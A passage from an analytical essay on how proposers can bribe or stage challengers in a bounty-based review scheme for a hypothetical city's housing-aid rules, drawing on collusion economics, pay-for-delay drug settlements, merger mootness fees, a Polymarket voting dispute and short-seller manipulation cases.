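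The developer can run the same tools on his plan before he submits it and revise it until they find nothing. To keep some advantage for the authorities, Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 strategies and shared the full set with researchers at the tax authority. The city could likewise keep its test cases private, but a proposer with the latest model won't need them. The city may do better to rely on information that isn't in any model, such as a tenant's knowledge of which buses run to the renewal office.

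## Collusion between proposers and challengers

A tenant who knows that no bus reaches the renewal office before it closes can take her evidence to the adjudicator, or she can ask the developer what he would give her to stay silent.

A proposer and a challenger can collude in two ways. The proposer can pay someone who has found the harm to keep quiet about it. They can also stage a fake challenge, either to collect the bounty or to get a ruling that does them no harm and stops anyone else from raising the matter.

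### What silence is worth

Suppose the bounty is $1 million, and only one person can prove that monthly renewal would make tenants lose their aid. If she challenges the plan, she receives $1 million and the developer loses his $20 million gain. Any bribe between $1 million and $20 million to stay silent would leave them both better off. With a bribe of $10 million, she makes ten times the bounty and he keeps half his gain. The tenants, who would lose $30 million, have no part in the bargain.

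If more people can prove the harm, the developer has to pay all of them, because a single challenge is enough to stop the plan. Each can expect the whole $1 million bounty if the others stay silent, so none should accept less. Paying 19 people would leave him at most $1 million of his $20 million gain, and paying 20 or more would leave him no profit. In general, a proposer can profit from buying silence only if the number of people who can prove the harm, multiplied by the bounty, is less than the proposer's gain.

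A bounty large enough to pay for searching may still be too small to prevent bribery. In the earlier example, a bounty of about $2.6 million attracted about 13 searchers, of whom about four would find a harm if one existed. The developer could bribe those four to stay silent for about $10.4 million and keep nearly half his gain. The city would need a bounty of about $5 million to make the bribes unprofitable, or somewhat less if the larger bounty attracted more searchers.

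The limit of 20 applies only if a challenge is certain to succeed. If each challenger had an 80% chance of winning, she would accept $800,000 not to bring a case, and the developer could afford to pay off 24 challengers.

It also assumes that the developer can find every able challenger and keep the payments secret. If others learned that he was paying $1 million to anyone who could prove the harm, they would study the plan to get paid. He also can't enforce the deal in court. Someone who takes his money can give her evidence to a cousin, who then files the challenge. He could withhold payment until the deadline for challenges has passed, but then she would have to trust him to pay.

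Finally, there may not be 20 people able to bring a challenge. If the only proof is the developer's own study of missed renewals, perhaps only one analyst has a copy. The city would then have to offer her about $20 million to rule out a bribe.

The developer could also pay people not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to hide what a supervisor has found. Paying someone before she searches could be much cheaper, because she doesn't know whether she will find anything. But the offer would suggest that there is something to find, and in an open bounty scheme another searcher could take her place. The danger is greater when a small permanent staff does the searching. For example, a developer could offer a consultancy to the one law clinic that reads every proposal, without mentioning any particular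 proposal.

### When a supervisor can take money

Economists usually study this problem with three parties. A principal relies on a supervisor to find out what an agent has done. In the city, the council is the principal, the developer is the agent and the challenger is the supervisor. Tirole set out the model in 1985 in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which he published in 1986.

In one of his examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The employer sees only how many parts the worker delivers. If the engineer can't take money from the worker, the employer can simply pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults.

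Suppose the worker can secretly share money with the engineer. Whenever a report of faults would cost the worker $100, the two are better off if the engineer reports none and they split the $100. The employer learns nothing and would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. If the employer can later observe something related to quality, such as customers' complaints, the engineer's pay can depend on that too.

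Tirole expected hidden transfers to be mostly favors rather than cash. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's research on a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Managers there found it very hard to get information from foremen, who usually sided with their workers. The foremen didn't need to be bribed, because they worked with the same people every day. A permanent tenants' advocate who meets the same developers every month could similarly come to rely on their goodwill.

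In the model, collusion does no damage in one case, when the supervisor is indifferent to risk and bears all the gains and losses from the agent's work. This suggests giving the right to challenge to someone who would bear the harm. An association that had to compensate its members for the full $30 million loss would refuse any smaller bribe, and the developer can't afford more than $20 million. A single tenant loses only about $3,000, so she would be cheap to bribe if there were no bounty.

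### Bounties that only the challenger knows

A developer who knows the bounty can estimate how large a bribe to offer the challenger. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) study what happens when the principal randomizes the monitor's reward and tells only the monitor its size.

Their model can be adapted to the city. Suppose one challenger has proof of the harm and the developer can make her a single offer. He gains $20 million if his plan goes ahead and pays a $20 million penalty if the city blocks it. If everyone knows the bounty, it has to be $20 million for a sufficient bribe to use up his whole gain. Now suppose half of all challengers get a bounty of $20 million, the other half get nothing, and the developer can't tell which kind he faces. If he offers a little over $20 million, any challenger will accept, but he loses money. If he offers a token sum, only a challenger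 with no bounty will accept, so he is equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $20 million. On average he gains nothing from either offer, although the average bounty is only $10 million.

Drawing bounties at random from a range of values, using the best probabilities, lowers the average bounty further, by an amount that depends on the penalty.

| Penalty if the city blocks the plan | Bounty needed if everyone knows it | Average secret bounty, two levels | Average secret bounty, best range |
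|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $5 million | $20 million | $16 million | $12 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $10 million | $6.1 million |

Secrecy saves nothing unless a failed bribe carries a penalty. Without one, a developer whose bribe fails is no worse off than if he had never submitted the plan, so he may as well try a low offer.

In the model, the monitor learns of the wrongdoing without effort. A challenger has to search for it, so even the lowest bounty would have to be large enough to make searching worthwhile. The bounties also have to stay private. A challenger offered a small bounty would want to show the developer her letter from the city to prove that a small bribe would be enough. The city could write these letters in a form that anyone could copy, so that they wouldn't prove anything.

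Secret bounties can also backfire. Some people would refuse a bribe out of conscience, and the developer doesn't know who they are, so he is already unsure what offer will work. Ortner and Chassang found that randomizing the reward as well can then help the briber. When few monitors have weak scruples and progressively more have stronger ones, a fixed reward is better, because a random one gives the briber some chance of meeting a monitor who is cheap to corrupt. Random rewards are better when weak scruples are the most common.

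The city won't know which case it is in, and it can't find out by counting challenges, because fewer challenges could mean that developers have stopped submitting harmful plans or that they are paying more bribes. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing how often monitors with different rewards report wrongdoing. If the city then moves a little toward the rewards that produce more reports, at the same average cost, wrongdoing should fall.

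They also mention Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as inspectors of electrical work and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. The city could similarly send someone to tell a developer that she has found a flaw in his plan, and wait to see whether he offers a bribe. The economist Felli proposes compensating people who leave a collusive deal and report what they learned from it. In the city, someone who brought proof of a bribe offer could receive the full bounty even if she had found no harm herself. But this would give people a reason to provoke or invent bribes, so the adjudicator would need a recording or a payment record, which a careful developer would avoid leaving.

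### Why patent challengers make deals

Patent disputes provide the best evidence on what happens when challengers can bargain with the people they challenge. A patent gives its owner the sole right to make or sell an invention for a limited time. If a challenger proves that the invention wasn't new, the challenger and all the owner's competitors can then make and sell it.

Under an opposition system, outsiders can contest a patent, usually by presenting prior art, meaning earlier publications or products that show the same idea. Thomas (2001), in *Collusion and Collective Action in the Patent System*, argued that oppositions would do little to improve the quality of US patents. A company that finds prior art would pay for the whole challenge but share the benefit with its rivals. It could also collude with the patent owner, for instance by accepting a cheap license in return for keeping the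 evidence to itself. Both companies would then profit from keeping everyone else out. Thomas added that some earlier users already had a legal defense against infringement claims, which gave them less reason to attack the patent.

His alternative was to recruit the public as private patent examiners. The Patent Office would pay a bounty to anyone who supplied prior art, and charge the applicant for it. A bounty gives people a reason to search even if they don't compete with the applicant and have no use for a license. But an applicant whose patent is worth much more than the bounty could still pay people more than the bounty to keep quiet, though this would cost more if more people knew of the prior art.

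### The first generic challenger

In 1984 Congress created a different reward for challenging drug patents. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug can claim that the patent is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe it. The first company to apply on these grounds gets 180 days as the only generic seller, starting when its sales begin. The Supreme Court's *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) cites an estimate that this period can be worth several hundred million dollars.

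The reward brought challenges, but some brand-name companies paid the challengers to stop. The case before the Court concerned AndroGel, sold by Solvay Pharmaceuticals. Actavis was the first to apply to sell a generic version. Paddock Laboratories applied later, and a third company, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs. All three settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par and an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years to Actavis. The companies said the payments were for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, argued that the services were worth little and that Solvay was paying for delay.

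The Court used an example much like the developer's bribe. Suppose a patent brings its owner $50 million a year in extra profit and has ten years left. If the challenger wins, the owner loses $500 million, most of which goes to consumers through lower prices. If the owner instead pays the challenger to drop the case, the two companies can split the $500 million. Since competition lowers prices, a challenger usually makes less by winning than the owner loses, so both can gain from a deal.

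The Court gave two reasons why a large settlement payment may not attract more challengers to a drug patent, even though it suggests that the patent is weak. Only the first applicant can have the 180 days of exclusivity, so later challengers have much less to gain. They may also have to wait about 30 months for approval if the patent owner sues them. The Court noted that outside the drug industry, patent owners almost never pay an accused infringer to settle.

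The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) says that a deal that delays the first generic applicant can also delay other generic companies, because they typically can't enter the market until the first has sold its product for 180 days. Of the 66 agreements in fiscal years 2004 to 2009 that combined payment with delay, 51 involved the first applicant.

A city could easily make the same mistake by giving the whole bounty to the first person to file. That rule is simple and encourages speed, but if nobody else can claim the bounty once she withdraws, the developer needs to pay off only one person.

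### What delay cost, and what the ruling changed

The FTC's study found that generic competition began nearly 17 months later, on a sales-weighted average, for drugs covered by a payment agreement than for drugs whose makers settled without one. The FTC expected payment agreements to affect about $3.2 billion of drug sales each year, and a mature generic market saves buyers about 77% of what they spent before. Multiplying these figures by the 17-month delay (1.42 years), the FTC estimated that the agreements cost buyers about $3.5 billion a year. With less and more pessimistic assumptions, the estimate ranges from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion.

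This assumes the payments caused the whole 17-month difference, though the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways. For example, a patent with more years left allows a longer delay whether or not anyone pays. At the time, the FTC was also asking Congress to restrict the deals. Still, many of the abandoned challenges may have had good prospects, since generic companies won 73% of the cases courts decided between 1992 and June 2002.

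In *Actavis*, the Court ruled by five votes to three that such payments can violate competition law even if the delay ends before the patent does. It did not presume them illegal, so judges must weigh each deal, including whether the payment only covers saved legal costs or fair value for services. They usually don't have to decide whether the patent was valid, because a large unexplained payment suggests that the owner doubted its validity. The city's adjudicator could likewise treat an unexplained $5 million payment from a developer to a challenger as evidence that the challenge was sound.

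Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that a patent already allows its owner to exclude competitors, so paying a competitor to respect the patent takes nothing from the public that the patent hadn't already taken. He also expected the ruling to discourage settlements. The FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021* gives yearly figures relevant to that prediction. The last column below excludes agreements whose only payment was for legal fees under $7 million.

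| Fiscal year | Final settlements | Settlements with delay and a larger or other payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 13 |
| 2009 | 68 | 11 |
| 2012 | 140 | 33 |
| 2014 | 160 | 11 |
| 2016 | 232 | 1 |
| 2021 | 199 | 0 |

Companies settled more often after the ruling, but almost stopped making these payments. The earlier rise in payments also followed a change in the law. The FTC reports that its enforcement deterred payments until 2004, and that they returned after appeals courts began to uphold them in 2005. Payments had already begun to fall in fiscal 2013, most of which came before the Court's June ruling. Companies may have expected the decision, since another appeals court had presumed such payments unlawful in 2012. Together, the rise and fall are good evidence that the threat of legal action can stop challengers from openly taking payment to drop their challenges.

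Brand-name drug companies may still pay generic challengers in less obvious forms, but it is hard to say how much. The FTC's *Reverse Payments* (2025) describes increasingly complex agreements with terms that might work as hidden payment. Some limit how much the generic company may sell, which can keep prices high for both companies. From 2018 to 2021, the agency found 23 agreements with such limits, covering eight drugs. In 2021, 17 of the 199 settlements contained possible compensation. FTC staff can't tell from the documents alone whether these terms harm competition.

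Having many challengers may not prevent collusion if there is enough profit to share. *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* concerns a cancer drug whose patents several generic companies challenged. Every case ended in a settlement, and hospitals and insurers allege that the companies split the market and kept prices high. In September 2026 the US District Court for the District of New Jersey refused to dismiss the claims it considered, but it hasn't decided whether the allegations are true.

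Drug companies could write payments into contracts and expect courts to enforce them, and since 2003 they have had to file those contracts with the government. A city would presumably make it a crime to pay a challenger for silence. The developer's bribe would then be harder to arrange than Solvay's payments were, but also harder for officials to detect.

### Challenges staged by the proposer

A proposer can profit from a staged challenge if the bounty exceeds his losses. Suppose a developer submits a plainly harmful plan and pays the $127,000 fee considered earlier, and a friend exposes the harm. If the treasury pays a $1 million bounty and the developer pays no fine, the pair make $873,000 and can repeat the scheme with another plan.

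A fine at least as large as the bounty removes this profit, because the friend receives no more than the developer pays. With a $1 million fine, the pair lose the $127,000 fee. Thomas's patent bounty has the same protection, since an applicant who arranged for a friend to supply the prior art would be paying the friend's bounty. The city would have to collect the fine in advance as a bond, because otherwise the developer could avoid it by submitting the plan through a company with no assets. But a bond that large would shut out poorer proposers.

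However, a fine equal to the bounty doesn't deter developers. A developer who hears that a real challenger is about to file can ask a friend to file first. The friend receives the whole fine and can return it, so the developer loses little by trying.

To deter collusion, the rollups that Landis describes destroy half of a forfeited stake. An operator with $240,000 at stake who arranges to be exposed still loses $120,000.

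The city could put the other half into its fund for adjudicators instead of destroying it, but it would need a larger penalty. Without a friend's help, a penalty of more than $5 million was enough to make the developer's plan unprofitable on average. If a friend can recover half of the penalty, it has to be more than $10 million. If the friend can recover only a fixed bounty of $1 million, $6 million is enough. The city could also keep all challenges sealed until the filing period ends, so that the developer wouldn't know when he needed a friend.

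A developer who wants his plan to pass can also use a staged challenge to protect it. His friend could argue that monthly visits are inconvenient, leave out the evidence that people will miss them, and lose. If the ruling prevents anyone from raising the subject again, the developer has protected his plan for the price of a $100,000 bond, when silencing 19 honest challengers would have cost him at least $19 million.

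The friend could even win on a point that doesn't matter. She might show that the office has no wheelchair ramp, collect the bounty and let the adjudicator approve the plan with a ramp added, but the tenants would still have to come every month. To prevent this, a ruling should settle only the points and evidence the adjudicator heard.

### Making collusion harder

The city could ban settlements between proposers and challengers. Senate bill S. 1096 would come close to this for drug patents by presuming a settlement illegal if the generic company receives "anything of value" and agrees to delay its product. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Myths vs. Facts* (2026), an advocacy paper against the bill, argues that settlements can help patients. Generic versions of Aubagio, a multiple sclerosis drug, reached the US market in 2023 under settlements, although some of the patents ran until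 2034. If the challengers had kept litigating and lost, patients might have waited longer, but the example doesn't show what would have happened if they had won.

The city could keep this benefit by banning payments to challengers but allowing agreements that improve the plan. For example, a challenger could agree to drop her case if the developer accepted yearly renewal by post. The adjudicator should publish any such agreement and keep the challenger's evidence, so that someone else could continue the case if the change was too small to help the tenants.

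A settlement ban cannot apply to someone who took a bribe and never filed a challenge. Punishing the bribe afterwards may also take too long to help the tenants. The AndroGel companies settled in 2006, and the Supreme Court decided only in 2013 that the FTC's case could proceed. Law360's *Teva, AbbVie To Face Trial Over Niaspan Pay-For-Delay Claims* reports that a long-running case about a cholesterol drug was still heading toward trial in 2026.

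Anonymous filing would make it harder for the developer to know whom to bribe. Even after paying everyone he knows about, he can't be sure nobody else will file. If he thinks there is an even chance that someone will, buying silence is worth only $10 million to him on average, and it stops being profitable at ten challengers instead of 20. But anonymity doesn't stop challengers from approaching him, and it makes staged challenges easier to hide. An official outside the case should therefore know who each challenger is and check for links to the proposer.

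Anonymity may not protect the analyst who has the only copy of the developer's study. If the city investigates only when she reports something, the developer can guess who talked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, conclude that when an agent can threaten to retaliate, the principal has to make investigations a less reliable sign that someone made a report. The city could demand the studies behind some proposals at random, so that a demand wouldn't prove anyone had reported anything, but some of its effort would then go to plans that nobody suspects.

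Assigning reviewers to proposals at random would make it harder for a developer to build a relationship with them. Tirole cites moving civil servants between posts as one way to keep long relationships from turning into coalitions. But if random assignment replaces open challenges, it also reduces the number of people the developer has to pay. Bribing three reviewers who could each earn a $1 million bounty could cost him as little as $3 million. Random assignment would work better as an addition to an open bounty, with the reviewers' names kept secret until they report.

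The drug cases suggest that the most useful protection is to offer later challengers the same reward as the first. If the first challenger withdraws, the next person to prove the harm should be able to claim the full bounty, and anyone who has withdrawn should get none of it. In 2021, nearly all the drug settlements that let a generic company start selling before the patent expired also let it start even sooner if certain things happened, such as another company winning in court. A later challenger who wins may therefore have to share the market immediately with companies that settled, which makes the challenge less worthwhile. In the city, however, repeated challenges would take up more of the adjudicator's time, and a rival could use them to delay a plan that harms nobody.

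## Whether the gaming moves to the challenge process

A rival who files one challenge after another to delay a harmless plan does to the challenge procedure what the developer did to the constraint list. He follows its rules and defeats its purpose. This suggests a general argument against such procedures:

1. An adjudicator has to apply some criterion to decide whether a challenge succeeds.
2. People can game any criterion.
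3. Gaming the adjudicator's criterion pays as much as gaming the constraint list did.

The displacement argument is that, if all of this is true, the gaming has only moved to the challenge process, and the city has paid for bounties and adjudicators without protecting its tenants any better.

An adjudicator needs a criterion, even if it is unstated. The city could ask a panel of residents to vote on whether a plan would hurt tenants without giving reasons, but their votes would still depend on something. If most panelists dislike paperwork, developers will notice after a few rulings and start submitting plans with very short forms. Only a random method such as a coin toss would avoid using a criterion, and it wouldn't protect anybody. But the criterion can be a question of fact, such as how many eligible tenants will lose their aid, rather than a text with loopholes in its wording.

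### An opponent who moves last

When the city relies on its constraint list alone, the developer moves last. He reads the list the council wrote and picks a plan it doesn't cover. A challenge procedure adds a move after his. He has to submit a final text, and challengers then look for anything wrong with it.

Suppose the developer knows ten ways to make housing aid harder to collect, and the list forbids six. He can use any of the other four and succeed every time. If people can challenge his plan, he has to guess which of the four they will miss. If five challengers study the plan and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing the harm, there is an 83% chance that at least one will notice it.

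The proposer won't choose at random, though. If he can find a harm that each challenger has only a 5% chance of noticing, five challengers will catch it 23% of the time, and that harm may still be large. He can also make his plan vague, which discourages skeptics from opposing it. So an opponent who can adapt makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it.

The adjudicator's standard is also fixed before the developer writes his plan. If the city rejects any plan expected to cut off more than 200 of its 10,000 aided tenants, he can design one that cuts off 190. He has gamed the criterion, but he has harmed fewer than 2% of the tenants. Under the two original rules, he could have cut off 2,000 without breaking either, because those rules put no limit on the harm that a compliant plan could do. A criterion that measures the protected interest itself does put a limit on it, at least for the harms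 it counts. (It would not count a tenant who keeps her aid but loses a day's wages every month.)

The limit also depends on an honest forecast. A plan that will cut off 2,000 people can pass if the adjudicator believes the number is 190, so the developer will put his effort into getting a low forecast accepted.

### What it costs to fool an adjudicator

A lawyer might find a gap in the constraint list in a few days, and the developer would then gain the whole $20 million. If somebody challenges the plan and the adjudicator upholds 80% of sound challenges, the plan survives one time in five and is worth only $4 million to the developer on average.

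Now suppose that for $2 million he can hire consultants whose forecast raises his chance of surviving to 40%. He should hire them, since their work adds $4 million to his average gain. On these figures, gaming the adjudicator is profitable, but it leaves him with an average of $6 million, less than a third of what he made when he only had to get past the list.

It still makes the city's job harder. A $5 million penalty was enough before, but with the consultants the developer would make $3 million on average despite that penalty, so the city would have to raise it to $10 million.

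The comparison could also change over time. If the consultants learn what kind of forecast the adjudicator believes, the developer can use the same method on his next ten plans, at $200,000 each. Unlike a constraint list, a challenge procedure gives outsiders a way to profit from false accusations, so a fair comparison has to include the harm done by dishonest challengers as well as dishonest proposers.

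### Predictable and unpredictable rulings

A defender of the displacement argument can also point out that the city seems to lose whether or not its rulings are predictable.

Suppose the adjudicator rejects monthly visits to the renewal office but allows quarterly ones. If everyone expects later rulings to follow this one, "quarterly visits are allowed" becomes a new rule. The next developer will propose quarterly visits that must be made within a two-day window.

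Unpredictable rulings avoid this but discourage good proposals. If the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless plan rises from one in ten to three in ten, a $5 million penalty deters anyone whose plan is worth less than about $2.1 million to them, up from the earlier threshold of $556,000.

The city can avoid part of this dilemma by publishing the limit of 200 tenants but keeping its tests unpredictable. It could wait until a plan is final before choosing at random which office will try it out, or which other town's records the adjudicator will examine. The developer would have to prepare for every possible test, while someone whose plan cuts off nobody would have little to fear from any of them. This works only for harms that a trial or a set of records would reveal, and a slow decline in new claims might not show up in either.

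So the displacement argument fails logically, but the gaming could still move to the challenge process in practice. Challengers have filed bad cases to extract payment, people have taken control of adjudicators, and accusers have profited from accusations whatever the ruling, each on a large scale somewhere.

### Lawsuits against mergers

When a US public company agrees to a takeover, its shareholders often sue, typically claiming that the company withheld information they need to vote on the deal. One shareholder can sue on behalf of all of them, and the lawyer collects a fee if the suit succeeds. Like a challenge, the suit comes before the decision takes effect and rewards a private party for objecting.

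For years most of these suits ended in a settlement in which the company added some information to the documents it sent to shareholders, the shareholders gave up their right to sue over the deal, and the lawyers got paid. In a study of 2,320 deals worth at least $100 million each, Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2019), in *Mootness Fees*, found that lawyers challenged 33–43% of the deals completed each year from 2003 to 2008, and 96% by 2013. It is hard to believe that nearly every large merger had a defect worth suing over.

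In 2016 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many corporate disputes, ruled in a case about the property website Trulia that it would no longer approve such settlements unless shareholders got something meaningful in return. But the court also said a company could end a suit by voluntarily publishing the extra information, which would make the suit moot because the court would have nothing left to decide. The company could then pay the lawyers a "mootness fee" for prompting the disclosure. Six months later the court awarded a $50,000 fee of this kind, holding that the information only had to have some benefit for shareholders, even if it wasn't important to their vote.

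Lawyers soon found that they could get these fees with less scrutiny in federal court. Judges there generally don't have to approve a dismissal that comes before they have formally recognized the shareholders as a group.

| Year the deal closed | Deals that drew a lawsuit | Of those, sued in Delaware | Of those, sued in federal court | Known cases that settled | Known cases with a mootness fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
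| 2013 | 96% | 52% | 32% | 77% | 0% |
| 2015 | 89% | 60% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| 2016 | 74% | 34% | 37% | 41% | 20% |
| 2017 | 83% | 10% | 87% | 9% | 65% |
| 2018 | 83% | 5% | 92% | 0% | 63% |

The fees were typically between $50,000 and $300,000. The percentages are minimums, because companies didn't always disclose that they had paid. As of January 2019, no case filed in 2018 had produced a judgment or a settlement, though serious cases take longer. Cain and colleagues also note that the law firms with the best record of winning money for shareholders weren't filing these suits.

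This looks very much like displacement. After one court adopted a stricter criterion, the share of deals that drew a lawsuit dipped, but within a year most of the lawyers had moved to courts that didn't apply the criterion. The move also had other causes. Many companies had adopted bylaws that restrict shareholders to the courts of a single state but generally don't prevent federal suits, and mootness fees had begun to spread before 2016.

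The gaming also seems to have shrunk in some ways when it moved. Lawyers challenged about 130 deals completed in 2015 and about as many completed in 2018, but the number of separate suits fell from roughly 550 to 350. Shareholders no longer gave up their claims in exchange for trivial information. Even a $300,000 fee is at most 0.3% of the value of a deal in the study. But the new fees got less scrutiny than the old settlements, which judges had at least looked at, because hardly anyone reviewed them.

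The stricter criterion may have worked well where it applied. Only six of the challenged deals completed in 2017 and 2018 drew suits in Delaware alone. Four of the six were management buyouts or other deals to take a company private, where insiders' interests are more likely to conflict with those of other shareholders.

Judges have since criticized the fees but have not stopped them. In 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to award one in a suit over Microsoft's purchase of Nuance (Adams, 2022, *Federal Court Rejects Request for “Mootness Fee” in Merger Litigation*). The law firm Seyfarth considers that case an exception because the lawyer had to ask the court for the money, while most fees never come before a judge. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reported that a federal appeals court had also criticized the practice, and that plaintiffs were still filing in federal court to avoid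 the Trulia ruling.

The city has an advantage because it can allow only one place to bring a challenge, but it could still attract nuisance cases. Suppose a tram company loses $200,000 for every week of delay, and a hearing takes four weeks. The company would pay up to $800,000 to end a baseless challenge that cost $2,000 to write. A $100,000 bond won't prevent this if the challenger forfeits it only by losing, since she can take the company's payment and withdraw before the ruling. A ban on payments to challengers would help. The city could also keep the bond of anyone who withdraws, unless the adjudicator finds that the proposer has changed the plan to meet the objection.

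### The Ukraine minerals vote

A stricter criterion doesn't help if someone can control the adjudicator. In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* puts the money involved at $7 million. There was no agreement, but the market settled as "Yes" after UMA's token holders voted on the question and one large holder cast enough "Yes" votes to sway the result.

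Polymarket admitted the market had settled too soon, since nobody had confirmed a deal. But it denied that this was a "market failure" requiring refunds, according to cryptonewz (2025). The same report links to a story about a "rogue actor" who had become one of the token's five largest stakers. These reports don't establish the holder's motive. Users suspected he had bet on "Yes", but he may have misread the question.

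The incident is worrying whatever the motive, because a few people have so many votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%. The 65% threshold that UMA adopted that spring makes it harder for a few large holders to impose a false answer but easier to block a true one. Any group with more than 35% of the votes cast can now prevent a ruling, which the five largest accounts could do together.

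Large holders can also influence people who vote honestly. If a large holder makes it known early that he is backing something other than the truth, the penalty for ending up in the minority may make honest voters afraid to oppose him. *SoK* adds that if a bad ruling then lowers the token's price, the next attack becomes cheaper.

UMA later restricted who may propose an answer, but disputes still went to the token holders under *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025). By November 2025, UMA had approved 177 accounts to propose answers. One critic, whose comments appear in the community guide Polymarket Guide, objected that the problem was in checking the answers, not in proposing them. The restriction would not have changed the votes in the minerals dispute.

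Token holders still vote on hard questions. In December 2025 they voted on whether Polymarket's own limited US launch counted as going live, a question on which traders had bet more than $59 million, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, and people were still trading in 2,347 of them within 24 hours of the dispute, so a holder with enough votes could bet on an answer and then vote for it.

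Suppose the invented city let token holders rule on challenges, and the voting tokens were worth $30 million in total. If buying didn't push up the price, the developer could buy 65% of them for $19.5 million and approve his own plan. If the tokens then lost a tenth of their value, he could sell them at a loss of about $2 million and keep his $20 million gain. Controlling the adjudicator would cost him about as much as the consultants in the earlier example, and he would win every challenge.

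A panel drawn by lot after the challenge deadline would be much harder to buy, because the developer couldn't know whom to approach until late. A single permanent adjudicator falls in between, because nobody can buy the post on an exchange, but the developer has years to befriend whoever holds it.

### Making money from the accusation

Someone can also profit from a challenge without winning it. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later for less. Some then publish a report attacking the company. If the price drops that day, they can take their profit before anyone has checked the report.

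In *Short and Distort* (2020), Mitts studied 1,720 attacks on companies published under pen names between 2010 and 2017 on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. Two days after publication, the target's shares were about 1.1% below the price expected from general market movements. By the fifth day the gap had shrunk to about 0.7%. Share prices showed no such recovery after attacks on similar companies by authors who gave their real names. Mitts also found unusual buying of put options, contracts that gain value when a share falls, on the day before publication, when hardly anyone but the author should have known that an article was coming. He estimates the total mispricing at $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per article.

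Mitts's explanation is that pen names let authors escape their track records. Investors stop believing an author whose attacks keep proving wrong, but that author can start again under a new name. Investors can't ignore all new names, because honest critics also have reasons to hide their identities, such as the cost of defending a lawsuit. Mitts acknowledges that he can't prove the authors made the trades.

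In *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), the short seller Carson Block disputed nearly every part of this. Only 359 of the 1,720 articles (20.9%) disclosed that the author was betting against the company, and shares targeted in those articles didn't recover in the same way. Most of the recovery came from articles published within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, when prices jump around anyway. The pattern also disappeared when he included slightly smaller companies. The $20.1 billion was only 0.02% of the combined market value involved. Mitts responded to the disclosure point by suggesting that some authors could be lying about their positions.

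Both men have a financial interest in the question. Block makes his living from these reports, and Mitts has worked as a paid consultant for companies that short sellers attacked. Still, the point about earnings is serious, because Mitts matched the two groups of articles by company size, industry, hour of publication and other factors, but not by how close they were to an earnings announcement. His study gives some reason to suspect manipulation, but doesn't show that it is widespread.

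A criminal case gives better evidence that the method can work. In June 2026 a jury convicted the short seller Andrew Left of securities fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, he made more than $21 million by taking positions before he published and placing orders in advance to close them soon afterwards. Prosecutors alleged that he recommended one thing while secretly preparing to do the opposite. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that the case didn't depend on his reports being false. Regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraud.

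The conviction also shows how punishing bad accusers can discourage good ones. Left had disclosed that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that he should have disclosed his intention to trade. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that other short sellers have changed their disclaimers, and that some investors are waiting for his appeal before deciding whether to keep funding short sellers' work. If those investors withdraw, companies that deserve criticism will face less of it.

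A challenger in the city could copy Left's method. Suppose the developer's company is worth $400 million, and the housing plan accounts for 5% of that. If a new challenge persuades investors that the city has a 30% chance of blocking the plan, the shares should fall by 1.5%. A challenger with a $10 million bet against the company would make $150,000 that day. She could then lose the case, forfeit her $100,000 bond and still keep $50,000. If the bond were larger but still fixed, she could cover it by making a larger bet.

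The city could require challengers to disclose such bets and hold them until the ruling. If the challenge failed, the price would recover and the challenger would gain nothing in return for her bond. If it succeeded, the shares would fall by the full 5% and she would make $500,000, which would help pay for her research. This rule would give her a motive to make only sound accusations, although she could evade it by having a friend place the bet. If the city lets challengers file anonymously to protect them from bribes, the official who knows their names should keep one record for each person, so that nobody can erase a history of bad cases by starting again.

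### When the displaced gaming is smaller

To compare the two kinds of gaming, the city has to add up the harm from evasive plans that still get through, the loss from delaying harmless plans, the value of harmless plans the adjudicator wrongly blocks, and the expense of the hearings. The procedure is worthwhile if the total is less than the harm evasive plans would do without it.

Suppose the city receives 20 proposals about housing aid each year, and one of them resembles the developer's. Without a challenge procedure, the tenants lose $30 million. If the city adopts one, the developer hires his consultants and still gets through 40% of the time, so the tenants lose $12 million on average. Somebody also challenges each of the 19 harmless plans, for money or out of spite. Each of those challenges costs the proposer $100,000 in delay, and the adjudicator wrongly blocks one harmless plan in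 ten, at a loss of $1 million each. Each of the 20 hearings costs $50,000. The displaced gaming and the other costs total about $16.8 million, little more than half of the original harm.

| Situation | Harm without the procedure | Total cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 evasive plan in 20 | $30 million | $16.8 million |
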